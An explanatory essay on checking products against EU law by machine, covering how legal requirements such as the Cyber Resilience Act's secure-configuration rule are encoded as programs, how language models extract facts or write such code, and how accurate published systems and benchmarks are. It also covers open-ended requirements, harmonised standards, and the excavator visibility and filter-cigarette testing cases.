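The pseudocode assumes that the product reaches the market after 11 December 2027 and that the risk assessment treats the requirement as applicable. It also lets the parties agree to drop both the secure configuration and the reset function, although the Act is unclear about the second. The reset clause comes after the exception in the legal sentence, so a reader could think that the parties must keep the reset function even if they agree on a less secure configuration. Some legal programming languages can keep such a question open. *Programming Languages and Law* (2022) describes one, s(LAW), that produces several answers depending on how the reader resolves an ambiguity.

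The encoder must also name the evidence for each fact. Annex VII of the Act lists the minimum contents of the technical documentation, including the product's intended purpose, its design, the risk assessment, instructions for users and test reports. The list does not include customer contracts, so a checker may have to request the contract that the exception depends on.

Consider three invented products that handle passwords differently. The first is a home camera with a different random password on each unit. The second is a stock door lock that a hotel chain buys with the chain's logo on the case. All the locks share one password, which the chain has accepted in the contract. The third is a pump controller that the maker designed for one water company's old control system, which cannot handle passwords. The water company agreed in writing to do without them.

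| Fact | Evidence | Home camera | Hotel lock | Pump controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure default | Test of a unit as shipped | Yes | No | No |
| Reset possible | User instructions, test report | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tailor-made | Intended purpose, design description | No | No | Yes |
| Agreed otherwise | Contract | No | Yes | Yes |
| Result | | Pass | Fail | Pass, by exception |

The camera satisfies the general rule. The lock does not, and the hotel chain's agreement does not exempt it, because adding a logo to a stock product does not make it tailor-made. The controller also fails the general rule, but the exception applies to it.

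Now suppose a language model extracts the facts, and the lock's sales contract contains the phrase "locks customised for our hotels". The model classifies the lock as tailor-made because of this phrase and changes that one answer to yes. Given that answer, the program correctly applies the exception and returns a pass. The code has no errors, but the result is a false pass, meaning that a product that does not comply is found compliant. If the model instead missed the water company's contract, the controller would fail, which would be a false alarm.

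An explicit specification makes such errors easier to find. The program can report that the lock passed by exception, so the assessor knows to look at the contract and the design description. It can also change one fact at a time to test whether the result changes. If the other facts about the lock are correct, a mistake about either the secure configuration or the tailor-made design would reverse the result, while a mistake about the reset function or the agreement would not. An assessor with little time should check the first two against the documents.

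### When the law changes

A specification is correct only for a particular period. The encoder has to update it when the legislature amends the law, and sometimes when only the official interpretation changes. For example, the European Commission published guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), so encoders must now check their definitions against it.

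Bae measured the effect of missing a rule change. In 2015 South Korea changed its size test for small and medium-sized enterprises from staff numbers and capital to revenue. A transitional provision, separate from the main text, let companies that had qualified under the old rules keep their status until 31 March 2018. Bae wrote the rules as a program and compared its results with the status that listed companies had stated in their annual reports. The data covered 10,901 firm-years (a firm-year is one company in one year).

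For 2015 to 2017, the program's results matched 83–86% of the companies' statements without the transitional provision and 89–90% with it. Outdated amounts mattered less. When Bae applied the 2025 revenue limits to every year from 2015 to 2023, only 3.5% of the size decisions changed. Complete agreement was unlikely because the companies' statements can be wrong and the program omitted some ownership tests for which Bae had no data. Still, the comparison suggests that updating the numbers in a specification is not enough.

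Links between code and law help the encoder find what to revise. Catala's layout provides them. *Compliance Management for Federated Data Processing* (Kokash, Belloum and Grosso, 2026) describes a prototype in which a language model drafts data-access rules and the system links each rule to the legal requirement behind it. But such links would not have been enough in the Korean case, because the transitional provision left the definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise untouched. An encoder who reviewed only the amended paragraphs would have missed the provision.

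### Three ways to use a language model

A language model can take over different parts of this work. The table compares three designs.

| Design | What the model does | What produces the result | Where mistakes can enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct judgement | Reads the requirement and the file, and gives a verdict | The model | Anywhere between reading and verdict |
| Fact extraction | Answers factual questions from the file | Code written by people | The extracted facts, or the people's reading of the law |
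| Extraction and encoding | Answers the questions and also writes the code | Code written by the model | The extracted facts, or the model's reading of the law |

Direct judgement takes the least work to set up because nobody has to encode anything, and it can handle requirements that are hard to encode. However, the model tends to fill gaps in the text. *Know Your Limits* (2026) compares models that judge directly whether one legal statement follows from another with a solver, a program that applies strict logic to formal versions of the same statements. The models often concluded that a statement followed when the text did not settle the question, because they relied on unstated assumptions. The solver more often returned "neutral", meaning there was too little information to decide. A model that reads a technical file in the same way might assume that a lock has a reset function because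 most locks do.

In the same comparison, asking a model to reason over the formal version by itself reduced the unsupported conclusions, but the model's answers still differed from the solver's. If the logic has to be exact, a conventional program should carry it out.

### A prototype for the Cyber Resilience Act

Bernabei and colleagues built a fact-extraction system for regulatory sandboxes, programmes in which companies test new products under a regulator's supervision. They presented it at a conference in Cagliari in February 2026. It covers the product requirements in Annex I, Part I of the Cyber Resilience Act, including secure configuration.

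A legal expert and a programmer first translate the requirements into Catala. The manufacturer then answers simple questions in a web form and uploads its documents in whatever format they are already in. For each fact that the Catala code needs, a language model answers true or false, gives a confidence score between 0 and 1, and justifies its answer in one or two sentences that cite the documents. The Catala program computes the result from these answers and the form. The manufacturer receives the result and the model's justifications, so it can see whether a failure was caused by the product, the documents or the model's reading of them.

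The system also stores hashes of the documents and results on a private blockchain. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. A regulator can later use the hashes to confirm that the documents are the ones the manufacturer submitted, but not that the model read them correctly.

Bernabei and colleagues tried the system on an invented Wi-Fi detector for gas and carbon monoxide. The product description covers its sensors, alarm volume and phone alerts but doesn't mention passwords, updates or encryption, so a model that followed its instructions would have to answer "false" to most security questions. This test can show that the parts work together, but not how well a model finds facts in thousands of pages of real documentation. They give no accuracy figures, and the confidence score can't substitute for them because the model writes it as part of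 its answer.

The instructions tell the model to choose "false" whenever information is missing or unclear. Bernabei and colleagues call this conservative, which is true for a fact such as "the product has a secure default configuration", because a missing document leads to a failure. But it would be lenient for a fact that triggers a duty. If the question were "does the product store personal data?" and the file did not mention it, answering "false" would mean the requirement to protect that data did not apply, and the product would pass. Whoever encodes the rule therefore has to phrase every question so that a missing answer counts against the product, or add a third answer, "unknown", that sends the file to a person.

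The system's backup arrangement is another weakness. The system normally uses OpenAI's models, but it switches to Anthropic's Claude if they are unavailable, and to Google's Gemini if Claude is unavailable too. This keeps the service running, but an outage could change which model reads a manufacturer's file. Under the accreditation bodies' approach to validation, a certifier would need separate test results for all three.

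### Code-as-Auditor

Writing the Catala code by hand takes a lawyer and a programmer, and the EU has a lot of product law. *Code-as-Auditor* (Kim, Kwack and colleagues, 2026) instead used OpenAI's GPT-5 to write the code and a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, to apply it to cases.

For each provision, GPT-5 writes one condition for when the provision applies, another for when a case complies with it, and instructions for any effect on other provisions, such as creating an exception. It also writes a checklist of the facts needed to evaluate the conditions. A verifier, also a language model, scores the draft from 0 to 5 on five criteria, including whether it reflects the provision's logic and whether the code is valid. GPT-5 revises the draft in response, for up to ten rounds.

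When a case comes in, the system rewrites each checklist question for that case and splits it into four parts: who had to act, what they had to do, when and where. The small model answers each part with true, false or none, and the code computes which provisions the case violates.

The four-part questions are meant to catch errors like one described by Kim and colleagues. A Korean agency passed facial images to outside companies in June 2020 and disclosed the arrangement on its website in October 2021. A model judging the case directly found that the agency had complied because it had made the disclosure. But the law required that the people affected be able to look up this information at any time, and the separate question about timing revealed that the agency had been in violation for more than a year.

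Kim and colleagues tested the system on cases under the EU's AI Act and General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and under South Korea's privacy law. The Korean cases are 406 published decisions by the country's privacy regulator, whose findings served as the correct answers. The table gives F1 scores (out of 100), which combine the share of real violations a method finds with the share of its reported violations that are real.

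| Law | Direct judgement | Best competing method | Code-as-Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 46.0 | 87.6 | 90.7 |
| GDPR | 43.5 | 57.8 | 61.2 |
| Korean privacy law | 29.4 | 43.0 | 55.3 |

The code mainly reduced false alarms. On the Korean cases, direct judgement found 87.5% of the real violations and Code-as-Auditor found 80.0%. Together with the F1 scores, these figures imply that about 18% of the violations that direct judgement reported were real, compared with about 42% for Code-as-Auditor. That is a large improvement for someone who has to follow up each report. But a certifier would worry more about the fifth of real violations that Code-as-Auditor missed, since each could become a false pass.

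The advantage over direct judgement also depends on the model. Qwen2.5-7B is small, and the gap was much smaller when Kim and colleagues compared their system with GPT-5 judging directly on two other tasks. On American telemarketing rules, Code-as-Auditor was right in 92.0% of cases and GPT-5 in 90.7%. On a set of tax questions, the figures were 82.7% and 78.8%, and the smaller GPT-5 Mini reached 81.3%. Much stronger models have come out since, so better accuracy alone may no longer justify the added complexity. A better reason to use the system is that an assessor can inspect the code and the answer to each question.

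Without the verification loop, the generated code did not run at all. Scores rose for about ten rounds of verification and then fell, and by the fourteenth round the F1 score on the Korean cases had dropped by 16.3 points. Kim and colleagues attribute this to overly deductive reasoning that drifts away from real situations. They acknowledge that the loop checks only whether the code is well formed and cannot confirm that it means the same as the law. The verifier may well misread a provision in the same way as the model that wrote the code.

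The Korean cases were probably easier than a manufacturer's file because GPT-5 had condensed each decision into a short description of the main legal points. Kim and colleagues note that this may have removed distracting details and facts that were hard to find.

Code-as-Auditor also treats missing facts differently from the sandbox prototype. If the case record does not mention a fact, the system does not count this as a violation, because a regulator who alleges a violation has to prove it. In conformity assessment, by contrast, the manufacturer has to show that its product complies. If a file had no evidence about the default password, the prototype would fail the product, while a system built on Code-as-Auditor's rule could pass it. Adapting such a tool for certification would require reversing this rule.

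*Neuro-Symbolic Compliance* (2026), a system for financial law, handles mistakes in model-written code by testing it against a known violation. It encodes the law and the facts of the case as formal constraints, then regenerates them until a solver finds the violation. This can repair an encoding when somebody already knows the right answer, but a certifier does not know the answer for a new product. Constraints adjusted to reproduce one violation may also be wrong for the next case.

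A mistake in the code is also more serious than a mistake in one extracted fact, because it affects every product the provision covers. But a lawyer can review the code once, before anyone uses it, whereas someone has to check the extracted facts for each product. A reasonable compromise is to have the model draft the code and a lawyer correct and approve it, then apply that same fixed version to every case. This approach depends on the lawyer being able to tell whether the code is a good encoding of the provision.

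### How far encodings of the same law differ

People who encode the same law independently produce very different results. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) summarises an experiment in which Witt and colleagues asked three experienced coders to translate the same provisions of the Australian Copyright Act into formal logic. When the coders worked alone, none of their rules were identical and only 3% matched in meaning. In a second phase, they agreed on a common list of terms before encoding the rules separately, and the share that matched in meaning rose to between 26% and 53%.

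It clearly helps to define the terms together, but about half or more of the rules still differed. The figures may exaggerate how much these differences matter in practice, because two sets of rules can look different and still give the same answer in every case.

In *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, Vernie and Grabmair (2026) had nine language models encode ten provisions of EU law, each as a tree of conditions that leads to a yes or a no. Another model matched the conditions that meant the same thing in different trees, and a solver searched for combinations of facts on which two trees gave opposite answers. Of the 360 pairs of encodings, 304 had enough in common to compare, and about half of those disagreed on at least one combination of facts. How similar two trees looked did not predict how many disagreements the solver found.

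One disagreement concerned the AI Act's ban on systems that use biometric data to infer a person's race. Vernie and Grabmair described a system of this kind for sale to police forces, which was illegal under four models' encodings and legal under four others. The Act contains an exception that mentions law enforcement, and the encodings differed on whether it covers any police use or only work with lawfully acquired data. The Commission's guidelines and comments from civil society groups show that lawyers also disagree about this clause. A company that used only one model to encode the ban would have adopted one reading of the exception without knowing that it was disputed.

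Other differences were plain mistakes. One model required two conditions to be met when either is enough under the EU rules on unfair contract terms.

Two encodings count as different if they disagree on a single unusual combination of facts, and some combinations may never occur, so these results do not mean that models' encodings give opposite answers in half of all real cases. The models also saw only the text of each provision, without the definitions, recitals and guidance that a lawyer would consult. For the secure configuration rule, a model would have had to encode "tailor-made" without recital 64.

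Bae's Korean data suggest that people who apply a law in practice can be just as divided. One sentence of the transitional provision allows two readings of what happened to companies after March 2018. The readings give different results for 189 firm-years. The companies' statements fit one reading in 130 of these and the other in 59. Bae found no official interpretation or court decision that settles the question.

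The method that Vernie and Grabmair used to measure disagreement could also reduce it. A certifier could obtain several independent encodings of a requirement, use a solver to find the cases on which they differ, and ask a lawyer to decide those cases before the specification goes into use. This is much easier than reading the code line by line, because the lawyer answers a yes-or-no question about a concrete product. The method cannot reveal a mistake that all the encodings share. Vernie and Grabmair found an example in the unfair terms rules, where two models both mistook one typical case for the full definition.

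Finding shared mistakes requires an outside record of correct decisions. Bae also had four language models write the Korean rules as programs, then checked the programs against his own reading of the law and against the companies' statements. For three of the four models, his method of selecting provisions for the model seemed to help more when the programs were checked against his reading than when they were checked against the companies' statements. Grading a specification against its author's own interpretation can therefore make it look better than it is. No comparable record can exist yet for the Cyber Resilience Act, because its product requirements do not apply until December 2027.

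## Requirements that need judgement

Open-ended requirements take judgement even when the assessor knows all the facts and the wording has only one reading. This is why the sample program for the Cyber Resilience Act needed an assessor to answer whether a product is "secure". The AI Act's requirement for an "appropriate" level of accuracy is also open-ended.

Three other difficulties can leave a checker without an answer, and each needs a different remedy. The table illustrates all four with invented rules about an insulin pump's alarm.

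| Difficulty | Example | What resolves it |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended requirement | The alarm must be "adequate", and tests show that it wakes 95 of 100 sleeping users | A judgement about whether 95 is enough |
| Missing fact | The file does not say how many sleepers the alarm wakes | A test |
| Ambiguity | The alarm must sound "within five minutes of a blockage", which could mean after the tube blocks or after the pump detects it | A choice of reading, made once for all pumps |
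| Conflict between rules | One rule forbids users to silence the alarm, and another requires a silent mode for hospital wards | A decision about which rule takes priority |

A checker wastes people's time if it asks for more evidence when the requirement needs a judgement. For example, if an alarm wakes 95 sleepers in 100, another test report from the manufacturer will not settle whether that is adequate.

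### Vehicles in the park

In 1958 the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule that bans vehicles from a park. He returned to the example in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). Cars, buses and motorcycles are settled cases, because anyone who understands the rule knows it excludes them. Bicycles and roller skates are unsettled, because they share some features with cars and lack others.

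An electric toy car shows why such doubts arise. The people who wrote the rule had decided that peace in the park mattered more than access for cars, but they hadn't thought of toy cars, so they hadn't decided whether it also mattered more than children's pleasure in them. Whoever applies the rule has to decide that, and Hart calls the decision "in effect a choice", though it can be well reasoned. Rules of interpretation can't remove the need to choose, because they also use general words that need interpreting.

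The ban on vehicles is clear in most cases and doubtful in a few, but Hart thought that for a requirement such as a "safe system" of work, the extremes were clear and most real cases fell between them. A pump that could release a week's insulin in a minute would plainly be unsafe, but few manufacturers would submit one for certification.

The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller doubted that even the core was settled. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) describes his example of a group of patriots who want to mount a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, but it is far from obvious that the rule should keep it out. Fuller concluded that nobody can tell whether a rule applies without understanding its purpose. Hart also accepted purpose as a guide in unclear cases, so the two disagreed mainly about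 whether it could cast doubt on clear ones.

Because the truck looks like an easy case, it is a bigger problem for an automated checker than the toy car. The toy car looks doubtful, which is a reason for the checker to refer it to a person.

### How regulators narrow a requirement

Regulators can narrow an open-ended requirement by publishing guidance. For example, AESIA's AI Act guide uses a smart insulin pump and a biometric attendance system to explain the assessment procedure. Such guidance adds to the settled examples but is not legally binding.

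Harmonised standards have more legal effect. Since 1985 the EU has confined much of its product legislation to essential requirements and left the technical detail to standards, as the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, explains. The process has four steps:

1. The European Commission asks one or more of the recognised standards organisations, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, for a standard.
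2. The organisation drafts and publishes it.
3. The Commission reviews whether the standard accurately reflects the legal requirements.
4. If it does, the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

From then on, products that meet the standard benefit from the presumption of conformity. The Ombudsman describes manufacturers who rely on such a standard as "automatically deemed compliant", which is slightly too strong. Adam Leon Smith writes in *Understanding the different types of standards relevant to EU AI Act compliance* that the presumption is rebuttable, so an authority can still show that a product breaks the law.

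The presumption makes a checker's work much easier, because the checker can compare the product with a detailed clause instead of deciding what "secure" means. The people who drafted the clause have already decided how much security is enough for every product that relies on the standard, so it matters how they work. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman asked the Commission for more openness about how AI standards are drafted (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

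Few such standards exist yet for AI. EN 18286, on quality management, became applicable as a harmonised standard under the AI Act on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It covers how a provider organises its work, so it can't be used to determine whether a particular system is accurate enough. In *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, Bisconti and Galisai (2026) say AI is difficult to standardise partly because it behaves randomly and depends on data.

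The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* announced a standard for connected products on 18 November 2026. Publication by a standards organisation does not create a presumption of conformity, so a checker also has to look up whether the Official Journal refers to the standard, and with what restrictions.

### Excavators that met the standard

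Restrictions matter because a harmonised standard can fall short of the law. EU machinery law required that the driver of an excavator could see well enough to work without endangering anyone, and manufacturers designed excavators to a harmonised standard, EN 474-1. After fatal accidents in Germany, one person sent two petitions to the European Parliament, claiming that poor visibility from the driver's seat had contributed. In *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2015/27* (2015), the Commission concluded that machines built to EN 474-1 did not give drivers sufficient visibility, and it removed the presumption of conformity from the clause on the driver's field of view.

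The machines had not changed. A checker that compared an excavator with that clause would have reported a pass both before and after the decision took effect on 28 January 2015, but only the earlier pass created a presumption that the driver could see enough. After that date, the manufacturer had to show this another way, which brought back the open-ended question.

CECE (2016), the association of construction equipment manufacturers, objected that losing the presumption of conformity does not make a machine dangerous or non-compliant. It noted that no national authority had taken action against earth-moving machinery over visibility, although authorities may act even against products that meet a harmonised standard. CECE has an obvious interest, but it is right about the law, because the Commission had found a fault in the standard and had not assessed each machine.

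Correcting the standard has taken years. In *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2022/621* (2022), the Commission kept the visibility restriction for hydraulic excavators. It stated a second restriction separately, because the standard did not require a warning when an operator attached a tool incorrectly with a quick coupler. CECE (2025) reported in October that work on a further safety amendment could not proceed.

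Under the AI Act, a restriction can also change who does the assessment. If the Commission attaches a restriction when it publishes a standard for biometric systems, a notified body must assess the restricted part, even if the provider has applied the whole standard.

### From a duty to a number

Standards often narrow a requirement by setting a numerical limit. Suppose a standard no longer requires an "adequate" pump alarm, but one that wakes at least 95 of 100 sleeping volunteers. Manufacturers then know what to aim for, two laboratories can compare results, and a program can determine whether the alarm passes.

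Replacing a requirement that needs judgement with a fixed number, such as requiring an insulin pump's alarm to wake 95 of 100 sleepers, has drawbacks. A manufacturer that could cheaply reach 99 has no legal reason to do so. The number does not show who the other five sleepers are, and if they are all hard of hearing, the alarm fails a group that may need it most. The number also takes no account of other protections. A pump that stops delivering insulin when the patient's glucose falls may need a less insistent alarm than one that keeps delivering it. Engineers may also design the alarm for the test conditions, such as a quiet bedroom, at the expense of the conditions in which people actually sleep.

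Hart argues that fixed rules work well where one factor nearly always outweighs the rest. For example, lawmakers can forbid killing and list a few exceptions. Where many factors matter and their importance varies, a fixed rule decides future cases before anyone knows what they involve.

One way to limit the loss is to make the number a minimum and keep the duty as well. A program can then fail an alarm that wakes only 80 sleepers, because this takes no judgement. An alarm that wakes 96 meets the minimum, but an assessor still has to consider whether it is adequate for the people who will use it.

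### Can a machine certify without a specification?

Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, predict that algorithms will take over compliance with AI rules. They concede that this depends on programs being able to encode compliance and on researchers being able to measure the results against objective right answers. Real grey areas, they write, would put the value of the approach in doubt. A sceptic could build this concession into an argument:

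1. An open-ended requirement has no fixed specification.
2. A certificate needs one, because otherwise nothing makes the finding correct.
3. Without a specification to apply, a model can only predict what an assessor would say.
4. A prediction of an assessor's decision is not a certificate.
5. Therefore a machine cannot certify a product against an open-ended requirement.

Open-ended requirements are specified for some cases but not all. An alarm that wakes nobody is inadequate under any interpretation, and harmonised standards settle many more cases.

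A certificate can be valid without a complete specification of the requirement it certifies. Notified bodies have issued thousands of certificates under the requirement that a device's risks be acceptable, and they had no complete specification of "acceptable". If they had needed one, those certificates would be worthless. Hart held that such cases have no uniquely correct answer, only reasonable compromises between competing interests. A certificate issued by a human is valid because the law authorises somebody to make that compromise.

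Prediction may be enough for settled cases. If every competent assessor would reject an alarm that wakes nobody, a model that reliably predicts their verdict also gives the right one. A model may be more consistent than a panel, since notified bodies' practices diverge and legal experts often disagree about the same case. Manufacturers of identical pumps can fairly expect identical treatment. However, a model trained on old decisions may extend them to products that the earlier assessors never imagined. Hart called a similar habit in lawyers formalism, which fixes the meaning of a rule and hides the need for a new choice.

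A certifier has to give reasons that the manufacturer can answer and a court can examine. In unsettled cases, a forecast of how assessors would decide does not provide those reasons. If six assessors in ten would reject the alarm, a manufacturer that loses its certificate still needs to know what is wrong with the product.

A language model can write such reasons, weighing the five sleepers who did not wake against the nuisance of a louder alarm, and it may do so better than a hurried assessor. This is more than prediction, so the third premise is also too strong. But the law gives the choice to someone else, and the model cannot be held accountable for it as a notified body can. A person or body with that authority has to adopt the reasoning and defend it.

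The argument therefore shows that someone with authority must take responsibility for the choice in unsettled cases, not that models are incapable of the work. In settled cases, a model could do most of the work, provided it can tell which cases are settled. Fuller's truck example suggests that this can be difficult.

### Reporting that a case is undetermined

A checker that can report only pass or fail has to hide these differences. A more useful one would have at least five results:

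| Result | When the checker reports it | Who acts next |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | The evidence is complete and the case is settled in the product's favour | The assessor confirms the finding |
| Fail | The evidence is complete and the case is settled against the product | The manufacturer corrects the product or disputes the finding |
| Evidence missing | The file lacks a fact that could change the result | The manufacturer supplies it |
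| Rule unclear | Two readings, or two rules, give different results | A lawyer or regulator chooses between them for all products |
| Undetermined | The facts and the reading are clear, but competent assessors could reasonably differ | An authorised assessor decides and gives reasons |

When the certifier returns an undetermined result, it should name the word that needs judgement, set out the facts on each side and cite the closest decided cases. The burden of proof is on the manufacturer, so the certifier should withhold the certificate until somebody has decided the case. That decision can then serve as an example for later products, so the number of undetermined cases should gradually fall.

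Marino and Lane also reject a bare label of "non-compliant", because whoever repairs the system needs to know which provision it violates and where. But they would let the checking program return nothing when it finds a system compliant. That may suit an automatic repair loop, but a certifier needs reasons for a pass at least as much as for a failure. They warn that a program may pass a non-compliant system because it never received the facts that would have shown the problem.

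The extra results can also be misused. A checker might call nearly everything undetermined and save no work, or a software supplier might tune its product to return few such results because its customers dislike them. Blind reviews by several assessors can reveal both problems. The checker returns too many undetermined results if the assessors all agree on most of those cases, and too few if they disagree about many of its passes.

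### Cigarettes that pass the prescribed test

EU law limits the smoke from one cigarette to 10 mg of tar, 1 mg of nicotine and 10 mg of carbon monoxide. A smoking machine measures these amounts by a method from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Many filters have tiny ventilation holes that let in air and dilute the smoke. Smokers cover holes with their fingers and lips, but the machine leaves them open.

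The Dutch public health institute, RIVM, tested filter cigarettes sold in the Netherlands with a World Health Organization method that blocks the holes in the filter and takes larger, more frequent puffs. RIVM's *What exactly do cigarette smokers inhale?* (2023) reports that every brand exceeded the limits for tar and carbon monoxide, even when the tar threshold was raised to 12 mg to allow for measurement uncertainty. Tar levels were 1.7 to 17 times the manufacturers' ISO figures. The ISO figures also ranked some brands misleadingly. The declared tar level was 3 mg for Karelia S crème and 10 mg for L&M Red, but the more intense method measured 30 mg and 28 mg.

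In 2018 the Youth Smoking Prevention Foundation, a Dutch campaign group, asked the product safety authority to take action against such cigarettes, and the authority refused. In *Filter cigarettes* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the ISO method bound manufacturers but not the general public, because the EU had not published it in the Official Journal. A court in Rotterdam then sided with the foundation. It found that the method took too little account of the blocked holes and was inconsistent with the directive that sets the limits.

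However, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Harmful substances emitted by filter cigarettes* (2026) explains that the foundation did in fact have access to the ISO standards, so it could not rely on a different method to have cigarettes withdrawn. The Dutch appeal tribunal annulled the Rotterdam judgment on 13 October 2026, and its ruling is final, according to Blik op nieuws' *NVWA hoeft toch niet handhavend op te treden tegen verkoop filtersigaretten*.

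The excavator standard gave a presumption that an authority could rebut, but here the directive itself prescribes the test. The cigarettes legally comply with the limits, although they expose smokers to far more than the permitted amounts. Appealing to the directive's purpose does not fully solve the problem, because the more intense method would exclude every brand that RIVM tested if the present limits stayed in place, and the lawmakers who paired those limits with the ISO method may not have intended that. Somebody has to choose a new method and new limits together. TabakNee's *So the tobacco industry can just keep on cheating?* (2026) calls on the European Commission to change the method when it revises the directive.

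A checker should therefore report a pass for these cigarettes, since a fail would repeat the Rotterdam judgment that the tribunal annulled. It should also warn the regulator separately that the prescribed test greatly understates what smokers inhale. To give this warning, the checker needs access to independent research, such as RIVM's measurements, because the manufacturer's ISO results don't reveal the problem.

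## How accurate models are, and what a pass then tells you

A certifier needs to know how often a checker gives false passes and how often it raises false alarms. Most published tests of language models instead measure how closely a model's answers match those of human experts.

### AIReg-Bench

In *AIReg-Bench*, Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that read technical documentation judge compliance with the AI Act as legal experts do. Hardly any such documentation is public, so they used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, to write it. The model first generated descriptions of fictional high-risk AI systems for eight uses, including credit scoring, exam proctoring and emergency dispatch. It then produced a plan for whether and how each system would violate a given article, and wrote an excerpt to fit the plan. The five articles cover risk management, data governance,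 record keeping, human oversight, and accuracy and cybersecurity. The instructions called for compliance in a third of the 120 excerpts and a violation in the rest.

Six experts, a mix of law students, law graduates and qualified lawyers, rated the excerpts, with three experts rating each one. They scored the probability that the system complied with the article from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). Ten language models then rated the same excerpts under very similar instructions, but only the experts could consult other sources. Marino and colleagues compared each model's score with the median of the three expert scores.

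The experts often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha compares the disagreement among raters with what random scoring would produce, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The experts' alpha was 0.651, which Marino and colleagues call moderate and too low for strong conclusions. Much of the disagreement came from one strict expert and one lenient one, and leaving both out would have raised alpha to 0.786. But some differences were specific to a case, such as the risk management of one credit-scoring system, which received scores of 1, 5 and 5.

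Four statistics describe how well the models matched the experts:

- **Weighted kappa** is also 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. It penalises each disagreement by the square of its size, so a four-point difference counts sixteen times as much as a one-point difference.
- **Rank correlation** measures whether the model puts the excerpts in the same order as the experts, from least to most compliant. A model can be too generous with every excerpt and still get the order right.
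- **Bias** is the average of the model's score minus the experts' score. A positive number means the model is more lenient.
- **Mean absolute error** is the average distance between the two scores, whatever the direction.

The table shows six of the ten models.

| Model | Weighted kappa | Rank correlation | Bias | Mean absolute error | Scored higher than experts | Scored lower than experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
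| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.863 | 0.856 | −0.225 | 0.458 | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5 | 0.849 | 0.838 | −0.067 | 0.450 | 16.7% | 25.8% |
| Grok 4 | 0.829 | 0.829 | +0.242 | 0.475 | 30.8% | 10.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.775 | 0.842 | +0.458 | 0.558 | 42.5% | 5.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.772 | 0.779 | −0.150 | 0.600 | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| o3 mini | 0.624 | 0.798 | +0.742 | 0.775 | 54.2% | 1.7% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the experts' score exactly for 60% of the excerpts and was more than one point away for only seven of them. GPT-4o and GPT-5 ranked the excerpts about equally well, but GPT-4o scored them almost half a point too high on average. The most lenient model, o3 mini, scored more than half the excerpts higher than the experts did, despite instructions meant to discourage this. Leniency is more dangerous than strictness in a certifier because it leads to false passes.

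Marino and colleagues tried to correct GPT-4o's leniency by replacing an instruction to be "rigorous but fair" with one to be critical and "harsh but fair". The bias fell from 0.458 to 0.125, but weighted kappa also fell, from 0.775 to 0.722, and the mean absolute error rose from 0.558 to 0.642. Rank correlation dropped from 0.842 to 0.791, which shows that the new instruction made the model stricter with some excerpts that didn't warrant it, rather than lowering every score by the same amount.

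Comparing Gemini's 0.863 with the experts' 0.651 does not show that the model agrees with the experts better than they agree with one another, because the two numbers come from different formulas and the median of three scores removes much of any one expert's strictness or leniency. A fairer test is whether the model comes at least as close to the remaining experts as the expert it would replace does. In a subset of 60 items, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed this test for all three experts, GPT-5 and Grok 4 passed for two, and the other seven models passed for none.

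### Real files, whole files and the product

A language model wrote the excerpts in AIReg-Bench, and none come from real documentation. The experts found them plausible, with a median score of 4 out of 5, but an excerpt written around one planned violation may be easier to judge than a file in which nobody planned the fault. Marino and colleagues revised their early, simpler instructions to the model because these produced violations that were far too obvious.

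The excerpts are also short, and each concerns one article. Some faults in a whole file, such as a dosing test done with an earlier version of an insulin pump's tubing, appear only when an assessor compares documents.

No one inspected a product either, so a convincing description of a test that never took place would earn a high score from both experts and models. The compliance professionals Marino and colleagues interviewed described real assessments as long conversations with technical staff and lawyers, but the benchmark reduces these to a single answer. The benchmark also reflects the law as of September 2025, before any harmonised standard for the AI Act existed.

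### A test on one company's documents

In *CTRAG*, Roman, Rafferty and Devereux (2026) used real documents. Their system checks a company's policies, contracts and reports against questions such as whether staff have assigned roles in a security incident. For each question, it finds the four most relevant passages and gives them to a language model with worked examples of how to decide. The material was 45 documents and 240 questions from one organisation, and professional analysts had already answered each question with pass or fail.

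The best version used GPT-4, an old model by now. It caught 85% of the failures, and 72% of the failures it reported were real. The published percentages imply the following counts for 183 questions:

| | Checker passed | Checker failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts passed | 83 | 25 | 108 |
| Analysts failed | 11 | 64 | 75 |

The checker missed about 15% of the failures and raised false alarms on about 23% of the questions that the company had passed. Of its 94 passes, 11 (nearly 12%) were false.

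These results depended heavily on how Roman and colleagues treated cases where the model found no evidence. At first these cases were a separate category, and the model put many real failures there. The researchers then counted all of them as failures. This fits the burden of proof in conformity assessment, but it also causes a false alarm whenever the model misses evidence of compliance.

The numbers may somewhat overstate the system's accuracy. Roman and colleagues chose the worked examples after studying the system's mistakes, and they do not report testing the improved version on a separate set of questions. They also did not measure how often the analysts agreed with one another. The system cut manual review work by about 60% at a large professional services firm, so a checker with these error rates can still be useful if people look at its results.

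### Security gaps and a very cautious model

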